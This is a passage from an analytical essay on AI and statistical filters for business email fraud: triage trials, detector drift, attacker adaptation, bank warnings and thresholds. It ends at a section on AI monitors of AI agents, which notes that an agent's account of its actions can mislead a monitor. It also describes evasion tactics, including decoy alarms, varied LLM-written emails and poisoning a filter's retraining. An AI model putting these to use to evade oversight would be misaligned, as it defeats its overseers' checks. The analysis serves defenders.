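Companies can also shorten the queue by having an AI system examine the alarms first. Microsoft sells an LLM-based agent that reads the emails employees have reported as suspicious, gives a verdict on each and explains it. The agent closes the reports it judges harmless, so analysts see only the rest. According to *Announcing Public Preview* (2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false alarms.

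Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the agent in a randomised trial with 167 security analysts from outside the company. The test emails came from a random sample of 93 emails reported by Microsoft employees. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Each analyst saw screenshots, the text and a list of links for 25 emails and classified each one. Analysts could earn up to $85 for speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying an attack earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless email.

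The trial had three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) received the emails that the agent had flagged first, and saw its verdicts and explanations.
- The "blind" group (59) received them in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to add mistakes to see how analysts would react to them. The researchers reversed the verdict on some emails and attached an explanation that fit the new verdict, such as one from a harmless email that also mentioned Microsoft 365. Each queue contained five malicious emails, including one the agent had supposedly cleared, and 20 harmless ones, including one it had supposedly flagged. This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on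 larger samples. Bono told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time.

The unaided analysts had a recall of 79% and a precision of 42%, so more than half of the emails they called malicious were harmless. In their queue, 20% of the emails were malicious. If only 12% had been, as in Microsoft's sample, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 28%.

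Bono then calculated how many attacks an analyst would find per minute if the agent closed everything it judged harmless. In the trial, the aware group reviewed all 25 emails, so these rates are estimates based on the analysts' measured speed and accuracy.

| Malicious share of reported emails | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, compared with unaided analysts | Share of gain from removing emails judged harmless |
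|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

Bono emphasises the 6.5, but that figure is based on the assumption that the agent never makes a mistake. The 5.0 is more realistic for Microsoft's own mail, because it combines the base rate in the sample with the accuracy measured on larger samples. The 3.1 is Bono's pessimistic case.

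Most of the gain comes from the shorter queue, because unaided analysts spend most of their time on harmless mail. At the speeds measured in the trial, an unaided analyst with 100 reported emails, 12 of them attacks, would spend about 23 minutes on the attacks and 211 minutes on the other emails. The remaining 13% to 22% of the gain comes from the agent's verdicts and explanations. Analysts who saw them spent 53% longer on each malicious email, but their total time hardly changed.

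The agent's effect on recall is less clear. If the agent is perfect, aided analysts have a recall of 88%, compared with 79% without help. If it catches only 80% of attacks, and analysts see only what it flags, their recall can't exceed 80% and drops to 70%. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono reports a difference of four percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the greater speed doesn't reduce protection. The trial was too small to support such a firm conclusion.

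### When the agent wrongly clears an attack

The aware group's answers on the full queue show how much the analysts relied on the agent.

| Agent's decision | Analyst's decision | With the agent's verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged an attack | Also flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Also cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Also flagged it | 54% | 48% |
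| Wrongly cleared an attack | Also cleared it | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw the verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Their tendency to agree with the agent also made them better at recognising harmless mail. Across 100 queues like those in the trial, seeing the agent's "not malicious" verdicts would prevent about 400 false alarms by analysts and cause 29 more missed attacks. The analysts had good reason to agree, since Bono had correctly told them that 95% of these verdicts were right, but doing so meant they caught fewer of the agent's mistakes.

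Bono found no significant sign that analysts accepted the agent's "malicious" verdicts without question, but each analyst saw only one harmless email that the agent had wrongly flagged. The six-point difference between the groups is compatible with both no effect and an increase of 20 points or more.

Because the agent's mistakes were invented, analysts may have done better than they would in practice. The agent had in fact recognised the attacks it was shown as clearing, so they were probably easier than those it would miss in use. Analysts working alone might therefore miss more than 17% of the agent's real misses. The sample had only 11 malicious emails, so different attacks could change the results. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, even a perfect score on 11 attacks is compatible with a true recall of 76%. Microsoft was also testing its own product, before general release, in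 a single session too short for alert fatigue to build up.

Bono argues against showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, because their agreement with the agent suggests they would add little. But when the agent closes these reports automatically, analysts miss all of the attacks among them, rather than the 46% they miss when they review them. A company could give analysts a random sample of the cleared emails without the agent's verdicts. They would judge each email independently, as the control group did, and the company could estimate how many attacks its agent misses.

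## What changes when attackers adapt?

When attackers adapt, a filter catches a smaller share of new attacks than it caught in tests on old ones. Its false positive rate depends mostly on legitimate traffic, which changes for other reasons. Attackers also decide how much fraud to attempt, so the base rate depends on how cheap fraud is and how well filters work. A filter's precision can therefore rise while losses grow, or fall because the filter deters attacks.

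### Recall on past and future attacks

Any test of recall uses attacks that have already happened. For the main test of BEC-Guard, Barracuda's filter for business email compromise (BEC), Cidon and colleagues randomly split a random sample of emails from June 2018 into training and test halves. Emails from one campaign could end up in both halves, so the recall of 96.9% applies to attacks much like those in the training data. One attack the filter missed asked for gift card information, which no earlier attack had done. Criminals have good reason to look for new requests like this one, while honest senders rarely think about the filter.

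The tests in *AURA* (2026) show that recall can decline over a decade. The developers trained their email filter on public collections whose real emails date from 2010 or earlier. The filter's recall was 97% to 99% on phishing emails from 2015 to 2019, but only 91% on those from 2024 and 2025, so the share of attacks it missed at least tripled. The paper attributes the decline partly to phishing written with large language models (LLMs). But recall had already dropped to 95% by 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year, so about half of the decline must have other causes. All the legitimate emails in the test came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so the results are weak evidence about false alarms on today's mail.

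A detector can perform much worse on newer data than on data from the period it was trained on. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained a detector on web addresses from 2016. Its recall was 86.3% on addresses from the same year and 56.9% on addresses from 2024, while its false positive rate rose from 10.8% to 19.3%. Training on addresses from 2021 instead raised recall on the 2024 set to 68.9%, but the false positive rate was still 19.7%. The addresses came from different collections, so differences in how they were compiled may explain part of the change. *PhishingHook* (2025), by contrast, found only a slight decline over nine months in detectors of fraudulent programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

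False positives can also increase without any action by attackers. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) studied the domain names that malicious software generates to contact its operators. They trained a detector on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on later ones. Between 2020 and 2025, its miss rate rose from 4.0% to 6.7%, and its false positive rate rose more, from 3.3% to 9.7%. Legitimate names had changed too, as new services and branding fashions appeared. About a third of the entries on a list of the million most popular sites change within a year. Lee and colleagues also found that retraining older kinds of detector every year helped only briefly.

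### Why precision barely shows the loss

The odds that an alarm is true are proportional to recall, so halving recall halves those odds if nothing else changes. The table applies this to the earlier example of a million emails with 20 attacks, for a filter that raises 1,000 false alarms and one that raises a single false alarm.

| Recall | Attacks missed | Precision with 1,000 false alarms | Precision with 1 false alarm |
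|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1.9% | 95% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0% | 91% |
| 20% | 16 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.1% | 50% |

If the better filter's recall drops from 95% to 50%, it misses ten times as many attacks, but its precision falls by only four points. A company that tracks only precision would probably not notice. The number of true alarms is more informative, since it falls from 19 to 10, but it would fall about as much if criminals sent half as many attacks. To tell which happened, the company needs other evidence, such as employees' reports of attacks that got through.

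The figures from Lee and colleagues show the opposite problem. Their detector's likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) fell from 29 in 2020 to 10 in 2025. The rise in misses alone would have lowered it only to 28, so additional false positives account for nearly all of the lost precision.

### A hundred versions of one email

Suppose a filter lets through 1% of a criminal's emails, and the criminal sends 100 different versions of one message. If each version has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that the filter stops all of them is 0.99^100, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. With 300 versions, that chance is 95%. The filter's recall is still 99% when counted by email, but it stops every message in only 37% of 100-version campaigns.

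Real versions of an email usually share something, such as the sender's domain or the site they link to, so their chances of passing the filter are not independent. Suppose the filter recognises the link in 90% of campaigns and blocks every version in them. In the other 10%, each version has a 10% chance of passing. Averaged over all campaigns, an email's chance of passing is still 1%. But sending 100 versions gives the criminal only about a 10% chance of getting at least one through, because extra versions don't help when the filter recognises the link.

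Shared features also help defenders after the filter misses an email. Once the filter catches one version or a recipient reports it, the company can search for others with the same link or sender, including those already in inboxes. If ten versions get through and each recipient has an independent 5% chance of reporting the email, the chance of at least one report is about 40%. The search prevents a loss only if it happens before someone has paid or given away a password.

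The reworded spam in Hao and colleagues' study indicates that criminals use LLMs to produce several versions of one email. Barracuda suggests that attackers compare versions, as marketers do, to see which get past filters and attract more clicks. The emails cannot confirm this motive, since an attacker might vary the text only so that no two copies match.

LLM-written versions can differ a great deal. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that LLMs had written for the same person. On average, only 20% to 23% of the distinct words in a pair of emails appeared in both, so a filter that looks for repeated text would find little to match. But the versions would still not be independent if they all led to the same site.

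Attackers who send many emails risk being blocked, because ordinary spam filters tend to block unknown senders who write to many people. In mail that such filters had already screened, Cidon and colleagues never saw anyone use the same address to impersonate an employee more than 20 times. Trying out different versions of an email may also work less well if the filter is unpredictable. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) describes an earlier mathematical model in which varying the threshold at random can force attackers to use less efficient attacks.

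### The base rate is the attackers' choice

The calculations so far used a fixed base rate, but criminals send more fraud when it becomes cheaper or more profitable. The next table varies the number of attacks while keeping the filter's recall at 95% and its false positive rate at 0.1%.

| Attacks per million emails | Precision | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1 |
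| 200 | 16% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 66% | 100 |

If attacks become 100 times as common, two thirds of the alarms are real and the analysts' work seems far more worthwhile, but 100 times as many attacks get through. If the filter deters nine out of ten attackers, only 0.2% of its alarms are real, and a manager who looks only at that figure might cancel the contract.

AI has made personalised fraud much cheaper. In the university experiment by Czybik and colleagues, an LLM personalised emails for about 3 cents each and 10.0% of recipients clicked, or about 30 cents per click. When people personalised the emails by hand, 24.2% of recipients clicked. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to produce each email by hand. At that pace, and with labour at $20 an hour, a click would cost about $47. This comparison combines two studies and an assumed wage, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

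At these prices, a filter doesn't raise the cost of BEC enough to deter it much. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 emails raises the cost of the text from 3 cents to $3 per delivered email. The average BEC complaint to the FBI involves a loss of about $123,000, so one success in 41,000 delivered emails would cover that cost. Criminals have other expenses, such as moving the stolen money, but most arise only after an attack succeeds.

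A good filter may also divert attacks to other victims. Suppose two companies each receive 20 attacks and miss half of them, so 20 attacks get through in total. One company buys a filter that misses only 5%, and the criminals respond by moving 15 of the 20 attacks aimed at it to the other company. The first company then misses 0.25 attacks on average and the second misses 17.5. The total falls only from 20 to about 18, because the increase at the second company offsets most of the reduction at the first.

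The amount of diversion depends on what limits the attackers. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) models an attacker who picks the best route to each target, given the chance of detection, and decides separately whether each target is worth attacking. In that model, protecting one route better can make the attacker switch to another route to the same target, but it doesn't increase attacks on other targets. A criminal who writes every email by hand has limited time and might well move on to an easier company. One who automates the work can attack both companies, so AI could reduce diversion between companies while increasing the total number of attacks.

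### A model of intruders who respond

*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models how intruders and a firm respond to each other. In the model, some users of a computer system are dishonest and decide whether to break in. A detector raises alarms, and the firm decides how many to investigate. An investigation costs money but may find an intruder and recover part of the damage.

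Suppose an investigation costs $20, finds a real intruder 80% of the time, and then recovers half of an average loss of $1,000. Investigating a true alarm therefore saves $400 on average (0.8 × 0.5 × $1,000). The firm breaks even when one alarm in 20 is real, because 20 ÷ 400 = 5%. The general formula is:

break-even precision = cost of an investigation ÷ (chance of finding the intruder × share of damage recovered × average damage)

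If more than 5% of alarms were real, the firm would investigate all of them, and breaking in would no longer be worthwhile. If fewer were real, the firm would stop investigating, and intrusions would increase. The two sides settle where precision is exactly 5% and the firm investigates some of its alarms. This 5% does not depend on the detector's error rates, so a better detector reduces intrusions but leaves precision unchanged. With precision fixed at 5%, a likelihood ratio of 950 implies one intrusion for every 18,050 harmless events. If the false positive rate becomes ten times lower, intrusions fall to one for every 180,500.

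A detector with low recall can instead increase the share of users who are intruders. Without a detector, the firm would check users at random, and 5% of users would be intruders. Suppose it installs a detector with 50% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and that investigating every alarm is not enough to deter intruders. The firm must then also check some users who raised no alarm, which is worthwhile only if 5% of them are intruders. The detector flags half of the intruders but only a tenth of the honest users, so intruders must make up 8.7% of all users to make up 5% of those who raised no alarm. The share rises because the firm is less suspicious of users who raise no alarm, and intruders take advantage of this.

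*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* concludes that a detector helps only if its recall exceeds a critical value, which depends on what intruders stand to gain and what they risk. The benefit comes from deterring intruders rather than detecting them. A firm that configures its detector with the intruders' response in mind is never worse off than it would be without one.

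These results depend on attackers being punished, which is more realistic for a dishonest employee than for a criminal writing from abroad. If the expected penalty is smaller than the gain even when the firm investigates everyone, every dishonest user in the model breaks in despite the detector. Email fraud may be close to this case, since the sender of a blocked email usually loses only a few cents. A filter still prevents losses by blocking attacks, but the model gives little reason to expect fewer attempts.

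In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) found that firms usually incur higher costs if they configure a detector for a fixed probability of attack instead of accounting for how attackers respond. But accounting for that response requires an estimate of the attackers' gains and losses, which is harder to obtain.

### False alarms on purpose

Axelsson mentions in a footnote that security experts have long advised getting past burglar alarms during the day, when guards are used to false alarms and pay less attention. His source is a US Marine Corps training manual from the 1940s. An intruder could also cause false alarms rather than rely on ones that already occur.

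An attacker can increase the number of false positives, even if honest traffic stays the same, by sending harmless messages that look suspicious. In the earlier example, the team opens 100 of its 1,019 daily alarms at random, so it has a 9.8% chance of opening the alarm for a particular attack. If decoys add 1,000 alarms a day, the chance falls to 5.0%. The company might then raise its threshold to shorten the queue, but that would lower recall. A fixed limit on daily alarms would protect the analysts' time, but decoys could displace real attacks from the list.

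None of the studies of email fraud described here measured how often criminals use decoys. Decoys may share features with the real attack and so help analysts find it. They would also be pointless against a filter that quarantines mail without review, unless the company loosened the filter in response to complaints.

Attackers could also try to corrupt the filter's training data. Cidon and colleagues retrain their filter, BEC-Guard, on mistakes that customers report, so a criminal with access to a customer's account could report fraudulent emails as harmless. They therefore have staff check these reports by hand before using them.

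### What each clue costs to fake

A clue remains useful if it is expensive for criminals to fake but costs honest senders little or nothing.

| Clue | Honest sender | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, personal wording | Little effort | About 3 cents per email with an LLM |
| Link to an established website | Already has one | Must break into someone else's site |
| History of emails to the company | Builds up through normal work | Hundreds of harmless emails before the attack |
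| Control of an employee's account | Already has it | Must steal a password and avoid notice |

Wording is the easiest clue to fake, and it seems to change fastest. An early version of BEC-Guard looked for sensitive phrases from a list that its developers had to update every day. They replaced the list with a classifier that learns the phrases from known attacks. In their design, the classifiers for text and links need retraining more often than the one that checks the sender. This fits Barracuda's finding that criminals mainly use AI to polish their writing and have not changed their tactics.

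One result in *AURA* seems to contradict it, but the test does not show that wording would remain a good clue against criminals who imitate a company's current mail. On phishing from 2015 to 2025, the part of the filter that reads the text scored 0.92 by itself and the part that checks links scored 0.46, on a scale that combines precision and recall and where 1 is perfect. The test compared recent phishing with Enron's old business mail, so the part that reads the text could have separated the two by topic or period. The part that checks links had nothing to check in emails without any.

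Links are harder to fake than wording, but criminals can exploit the reputation of a site they have broken into. Many of the attacks that BEC-Guard missed contained links to fairly popular hijacked websites.

A sending history takes more work to build. Cidon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send a company hundreds of harmless emails from an address before using it for fraud, but this would make each attack more expensive. Their search for attacks found no attacker who had used an address between 21 and 100 times, but it left out addresses used more than 100 times, so it would have missed the most patient attackers. The developers could train the filter on artificial examples of such attacks, though this would reduce its precision somewhat.

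Control of an employee's account is probably the hardest clue to fake, and also the most useful to a criminal, because it comes with the employee's real email address and history. The theft can still leave other traces, such as an unusual login or a new rule that deletes sent mail.

Attacks that avoid even the clues that are hard to remove may also be less convincing. Cidon and colleagues suspect that the email from "Accountant" that BEC-Guard missed was less likely to fool anyone than one sent in a colleague's name. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a survey, notes that a low detection threshold forces attackers to weaken their attacks to stay hidden, though it also causes more false positives. If attacks that evade detection are less convincing, losses would grow more slowly than the number of missed attacks.

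Relying on history puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, since a new supplier has no more history with the company than a criminal does. New employees have the same problem when they write from a private address. Cidon and colleagues found that BEC-Guard works well with about a month of past email.

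## Where should the threshold be set, and what should an alarm trigger?

A company should set the threshold where the expected loss from ignoring an item equals the expected loss from acting on it. If acting causes little loss and ignoring fraud could cause a large one, it can be worth acting on alarms that are wrong more than 99% of the time. A more disruptive response, such as refusing a payment, needs much stronger evidence. In the best available experiment, bank warnings worked well only when the app also offered an easy way to cancel. There is little direct evidence on payment delays.

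### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is fraudulent, given everything the filter knows about it. Let c be the cost of acting on an honest item, and L the loss that acting prevents when the item is fraudulent. Acting saves L with probability p and wastes c with probability 1 − p, so it pays off on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

p > c ÷ (c + L)

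Suppose a false alarm costs $50 in staff time and delay, and a successful business email compromise (BEC) attack costs $100,000, somewhat less than the average loss reported in BEC complaints to the FBI. An alarm is then worth acting on if the probability that it is real is at least 50 ÷ 100,050, or about one in 2,000 (0.05%).

The filter in the million-email example has a precision of 1.9% and passes this test. Acting on all its alarms wastes $50,000 on the false ones and prevents $1.9 million in losses.

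But precision is an average over all alarms, and the rule applies to each one. Suppose the company lowers its threshold to catch the twentieth attack, which adds 10,000 false alarms. Overall precision would be 0.18%, still above the cut-off, but the extra alarms would cost $500,000 and prevent a loss of $100,000. The company should therefore leave the threshold where it was.

To satisfy the rule when one email in 50,000 is an attack, the evidence must multiply the odds of fraud by at least (50 ÷ 100,000) × 49,999, or about 25. If attacks become ten times as common, a factor of about 2.5 is enough.

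L includes only the loss that the response prevents. If a warning stops one attack in five, L is $20,000 rather than $100,000, and the cut-off is about five times as high.

### When low precision is a real problem

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a firm whose detector raises mostly false alarms. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting for a calculated time before acting, which lets more evidence accumulate but also gives a real intruder more time. In its simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than common alternatives, such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

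The cost rule makes low precision look harmless because it assumes that the company can respond to every alarm and that every false alarm costs the same. Neither assumption holds for a team that can open only 100 alarms a day. If the least suspicious alarm it opens has a 1% chance of being real, opening a less suspicious one instead gives up as much as $1,000 in expected savings. The team's effective threshold is then 1%, and setting it lower would only add alarms the team can't open. But if a review costs $50, a company that doesn't open alarms with a 0.9% chance of being real probably has too few analysts, because each of those reviews would save about $900 on average before its cost.

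Even when the average cost is $50, a few people may be seriously harmed. If a bank delays a house deposit and the purchase falls through, the customer may lose thousands. With c at $5,000, the cut-off for a $100,000 fraud rises to 4.8%. The bank chooses the threshold, but it may not account for this loss because the customer bears it.

The cost of stopping each attack can also grow with the number of alarms. Suppose a warning banner takes ten cents' worth of an honest recipient's attention and stops 20% of attacks. The banner is then worth showing on any email with more than a one in 200,000 chance of being an attack, so a company with one attack in 50,000 emails should put it on every email. Employees would soon stop reading it, a form of alert fatigue. If the banner then stopped only one attack in 1,000, the cut-off would rise to 0.1%, and the banner would no longer be worth showing on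 ordinary mail. A company therefore has to measure how well a response works when used as often as planned.

### Matching the response to the probability

A filter can trigger different responses at different probabilities. Moving to a stronger response is worthwhile when

p > extra cost ÷ (extra cost + extra loss prevented)

The table applies this to an email that asks for a $100,000 payment, like the one to Joe Barnes. Each response includes the ones above it. The costs and the shares of attacks stopped are assumptions.

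| Response | Cost if the email is honest | Attacks stopped | Worth using when the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a warning banner | $0.10 | 20% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Delay the payment and call the sender on a known number | $10 | 80% | 1 in 6,000 |
| Require a second approver | $50 | 90% | 1 in 250 |
| Quarantine the email until a specialist reviews it | $150 | 95% | 1 in 50 |
| Refuse the payment | $2,000 | 99% | 1 in 3 |

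An alarm with a 1.9% chance of being real would justify the call and the second approver, but not quite quarantine. An alarm from BEC-Guard, Barracuda's filter, would justify refusal, since 98% of its alarms were real.

The employee has to call back on a number from the company's own records, because a fraudulent email may supply the criminal's number. A callback also helps against cloned voices, because a criminal who can imitate the chief executive on an incoming call usually can't answer the executive's phone. A delay does little unless someone uses the time to check the request.

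### Do bank warnings work?

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings on about 9,000 British adults. Each participant handled three payment requests in a simulated banking app: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was a scam and contained clues that it was fraudulent. Participants had a financial incentive to pay the honest requests and avoid the scam.

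The standard version of the app showed warnings similar to the ones banks already used. Other versions added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone the payment, added messages about the money at risk, or showed warnings mainly on payments that looked risky.

| Version of the app | Paid the scam | Paid honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard warnings and buttons | 10% | 43% |
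| Standard warnings, buttons and messages about losses | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | No significant change | 65% |
| Targeted warnings and buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made the largest difference. Without them, messages about losses lowered the share of people who paid the scam request only to about 18%, and had no significant effect when the scam was the third request. Targeted warnings with buttons still reduced the share from 18% to 1% when the scam came third.

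A third of the requests in the experiment were scams, so its results look better than they would at a realistic base rate. Compared with the standard app, targeted warnings with buttons reduced scam payments by 18 percentage points and honest payments by 7. If the same effects held where one payment in 1,000 was a scam, the bank would lose about 390 honest payments for each scam it stopped, compared with 3.5 where one in ten was a scam.

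Fewer honest payments would probably be lost in real use than in the study. The researchers had told participants that some requests might be fake, and even with the standard app, participants left 43% of the honest requests unpaid. Real customers rarely abandon a payment they have chosen to make.

The experiment also tested false alarms by giving some participants a version that wrongly treated honest requests as risky. Their completion rate for honest payments was about 3 percentage points lower than that of participants with an accurate version, and they were no more or less likely to pay the scam. Three payments are too few to show how customers would respond after months of false warnings.

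Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, also favours fewer warnings aimed at riskier payments. It adds that buyers may already have decided by the time they pay, so a warning on the marketplace where they find the offer might work better.

Banks' own figures are harder to interpret. According to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025), over two months customers of the Australian bank abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million after seeing its scam alerts. Abandoning a payment prevents fraud only if the money would have gone to a criminal, and Akesson and colleagues' results suggest that some of these payments were legitimate.

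### Payment delays in Britain

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment by up to a further 72 hours, according to *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party.

The government's estimates suggest that most fraud alerts on payments are false. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review by the committee that checks such estimates, reports that between 2.7 and 16.4 million payments would raise a potential fraud alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that victims made about 40,000 scam payments a month in 2023, which is about 480,000 a year. If the alert figures are also annual,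 at most 3% to 18% of alerts would be for real scams, even if every scam raised an alert.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much a delay costs. British banks recorded almost half a million such scams in 2025, with an average loss of a little under £1,000. If delaying an honest payment costs £50 and the check always stops a scam, delaying every flagged payment is worthwhile when more than about 5% of them are scams. That condition is met at the low estimate of alerts but not at the high one. If a delay costs £10, delaying them all could be worthwhile at both.

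The government expected the law to bring a net benefit of £87.7 million, nearly all from banks reimbursing fewer victims, but it did not put a monetary value on delays to honest payments. The law lets small and medium-sized businesses opt out if their bank agrees, which makes sense for firms that would suffer most from a late payment.

In the same month, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This raised L for banks that had left most of the loss with the customer. Many responded with more targeted warnings, delays on risky payments and calls to customers. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams then fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, while banks' other costs rose by £44 million to £56 million.

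The rule applied to all banks at once, so there was no comparison group. Losses from scam payments sent abroad also rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. The evaluation did not cover the law on payment delays, so its estimate cannot show how well delays work. It found more obstacles to payment, mainly for risky transactions, but little evidence of wider harm. The finding on wider harm is based partly on the continued growth of instant payments, which does not measure how many honest customers had to wait.

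The reimbursement rules could also encourage banks to warn too often. A bank may refuse a claim if the customer ignored a clear warning through gross negligence, so extra warnings might reduce what it has to pay. Data from the regulator, PSR (2026), show that banks have so far rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care with the payment or the claim. But Frontier Economics found one firm that rejected 32% of its cases on these grounds, while most larger firms rejected fewer than 1%.

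### Instructions as a threshold

A large language model (LLM) used as a filter may give only a verdict, with no score to compare with a threshold. In that case, how cautious it is depends heavily on its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured this effect with 11 models and 10 system prompts. Each model acted as an email assistant and decided whether to follow or block the links in 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. An LLM wrote the emails, but the phishing links were real. The table shows the average results for five of the prompts.

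| Main instruction | Phishing let through | Honest emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Be helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Do the task (no further guidance) | 43% | 23% |
| Avoid delays | 55% | 26% |

When told to put security first, the models missed less phishing but blocked more legitimate mail than they did without guidance, much as if their threshold had been lowered. Telling them to avoid delays increased both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do, so a prompt can also make a model worse at distinguishing phishing from legitimate mail.

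Changing the prompt raised the share of phishing emails that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini let through from less than 1% to 97%. More security wording did not always make a model catch more phishing. A security-focused system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 53% to 98.5%, but adding similar wording to the request for each email lowered it to 86%.

In a million emails with 20 attacks, the average security-first model would catch about 19 attacks and block 570,000 honest emails. At $50 each, those false alarms would cost $28.5 million, compared with $1.9 million in prevented losses.

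Litvak got better results by telling models which clue to use. When GPT-4o-mini was told to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, it had a recall of 93.7% and a false positive rate of 3.8%. In the same million emails, its precision would be about 0.05%, almost exactly the precision needed to break even if each false alarm costs $50.

That result depends on the test emails, because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the honest ones. Real colleagues often send links to shared documents or video meetings on other companies' sites. When Litvak tested 100 honest emails with such links, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them. A criminal can also pass the check by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. The model caught only 30% of 73 such phishing emails.

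A revised prompt let models block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 77% of the 73 emails, and its overall false positive rate rose to 8.2%. With the same prompt, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 68% of legitimate emails. These rates are dated because the AI companies have since released newer models. Still, an operator who changes the model or the prompt should remeasure both error rates.

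Litvak also ranked the combinations by a score that penalises false positives steeply once they approach 10%. Only four of the 110 combinations did well on this score. The top one still blocked 5% of honest emails, or 50,000 per million, so the score is far too lenient for ordinary business mail.

Malik and colleagues found that models' probability ratings are poorly calibrated, so an operator cannot apply a cut-off of 0.05% to them directly. It can instead group past emails by the model's rating and count how many in each group were fraudulent. The operator also has to decide what to do when the model gives no usable verdict. This happened with 20% of Llama 4 Scout's answers in most of Litvak's tests, often enough for that decision to matter more than the threshold.

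### What a buyer should ask for

Suppose a vendor trains a filter on mail from before 2026 and runs it on three million messages that 40 companies receive in March 2026. The filter raises 57 alarms, of which 45 are real attacks and 12 are false. Employees' reports and later searches of stored mail reveal another 15 attacks that it missed. The table shows how the vendor should report these results.

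| What to ask for | Result in this example |
|---|---|
| False positives per million real messages | 4 (95% confidence interval: 2 to 7) |
| Recall, and how the vendor looked for misses | 75% of known attacks (63% to 84%), from employees' reports and later searches |
| Base rate in the test | 1 in 50,000 |
| Dates of the training and test data | Before 2026, and March 2026 |
| Results by language and group | The same counts for each |

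With these figures, a buyer can estimate precision for its own mail. The filter's precision in the test was 79%, but at a company with one attack in 500,000 messages it would be about 27%. The buyer should also ask for results at several thresholds, because its own costs and losses may make a different threshold better. If the filter uses an LLM, the buyer also needs the model version and the exact prompt.

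The confidence intervals matter most when the test includes few attacks. For example, Litvak's 30% recall on 73 emails is compatible with a true recall from 21% to 41%.

The vendor should also record what happens to honest people after a false alarm, including how long they wait. RPC rated the monitoring plan for Britain's payment delays as weak, partly because it gave too little detail on what data the regulator would collect. Banks could report how many honest payments they delayed, and for how long.

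Results by language and group can reveal harm that an average hides. If 30,000 of the three million messages were in Portuguese and produced five of the 12 false alarms, the false positive rate would be 167 per million for Portuguese and about 2 per million for all other mail. Even if there were no false alarms in Portuguese, by the rule of three the vendor could conclude only that the rate was probably below 100 per million. It would need to test more Portuguese mail before claiming that the filter treats both groups equally well.

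## What does this imply for AI that monitors AI?

The arithmetic of rare events applies to AI monitoring as it does to fraud screening. A monitor is an AI system that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags suspected misconduct or misuse. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of honest work will raise about 110 false alarms for every true one. AI companies have a much fuller record of events than an email filter does, but the AI's account of its actions can mislead the monitor.

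Companies use monitors to screen customers' requests and stop people from using a model for fraud, hacking or weapons. They also use monitors to check AI agents for deception and unauthorised actions.

### Screening customers for misuse

A criminal who drafts fraudulent emails with a chatbot leaves a record at the company that runs it before any victim receives a message. Anthropic has reported several cases of misuse of its Claude models, including a large-scale extortion operation and a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea. Such reports include only the misuse a company found, so readers cannot calculate the base rate of misuse or the company's recall from them.

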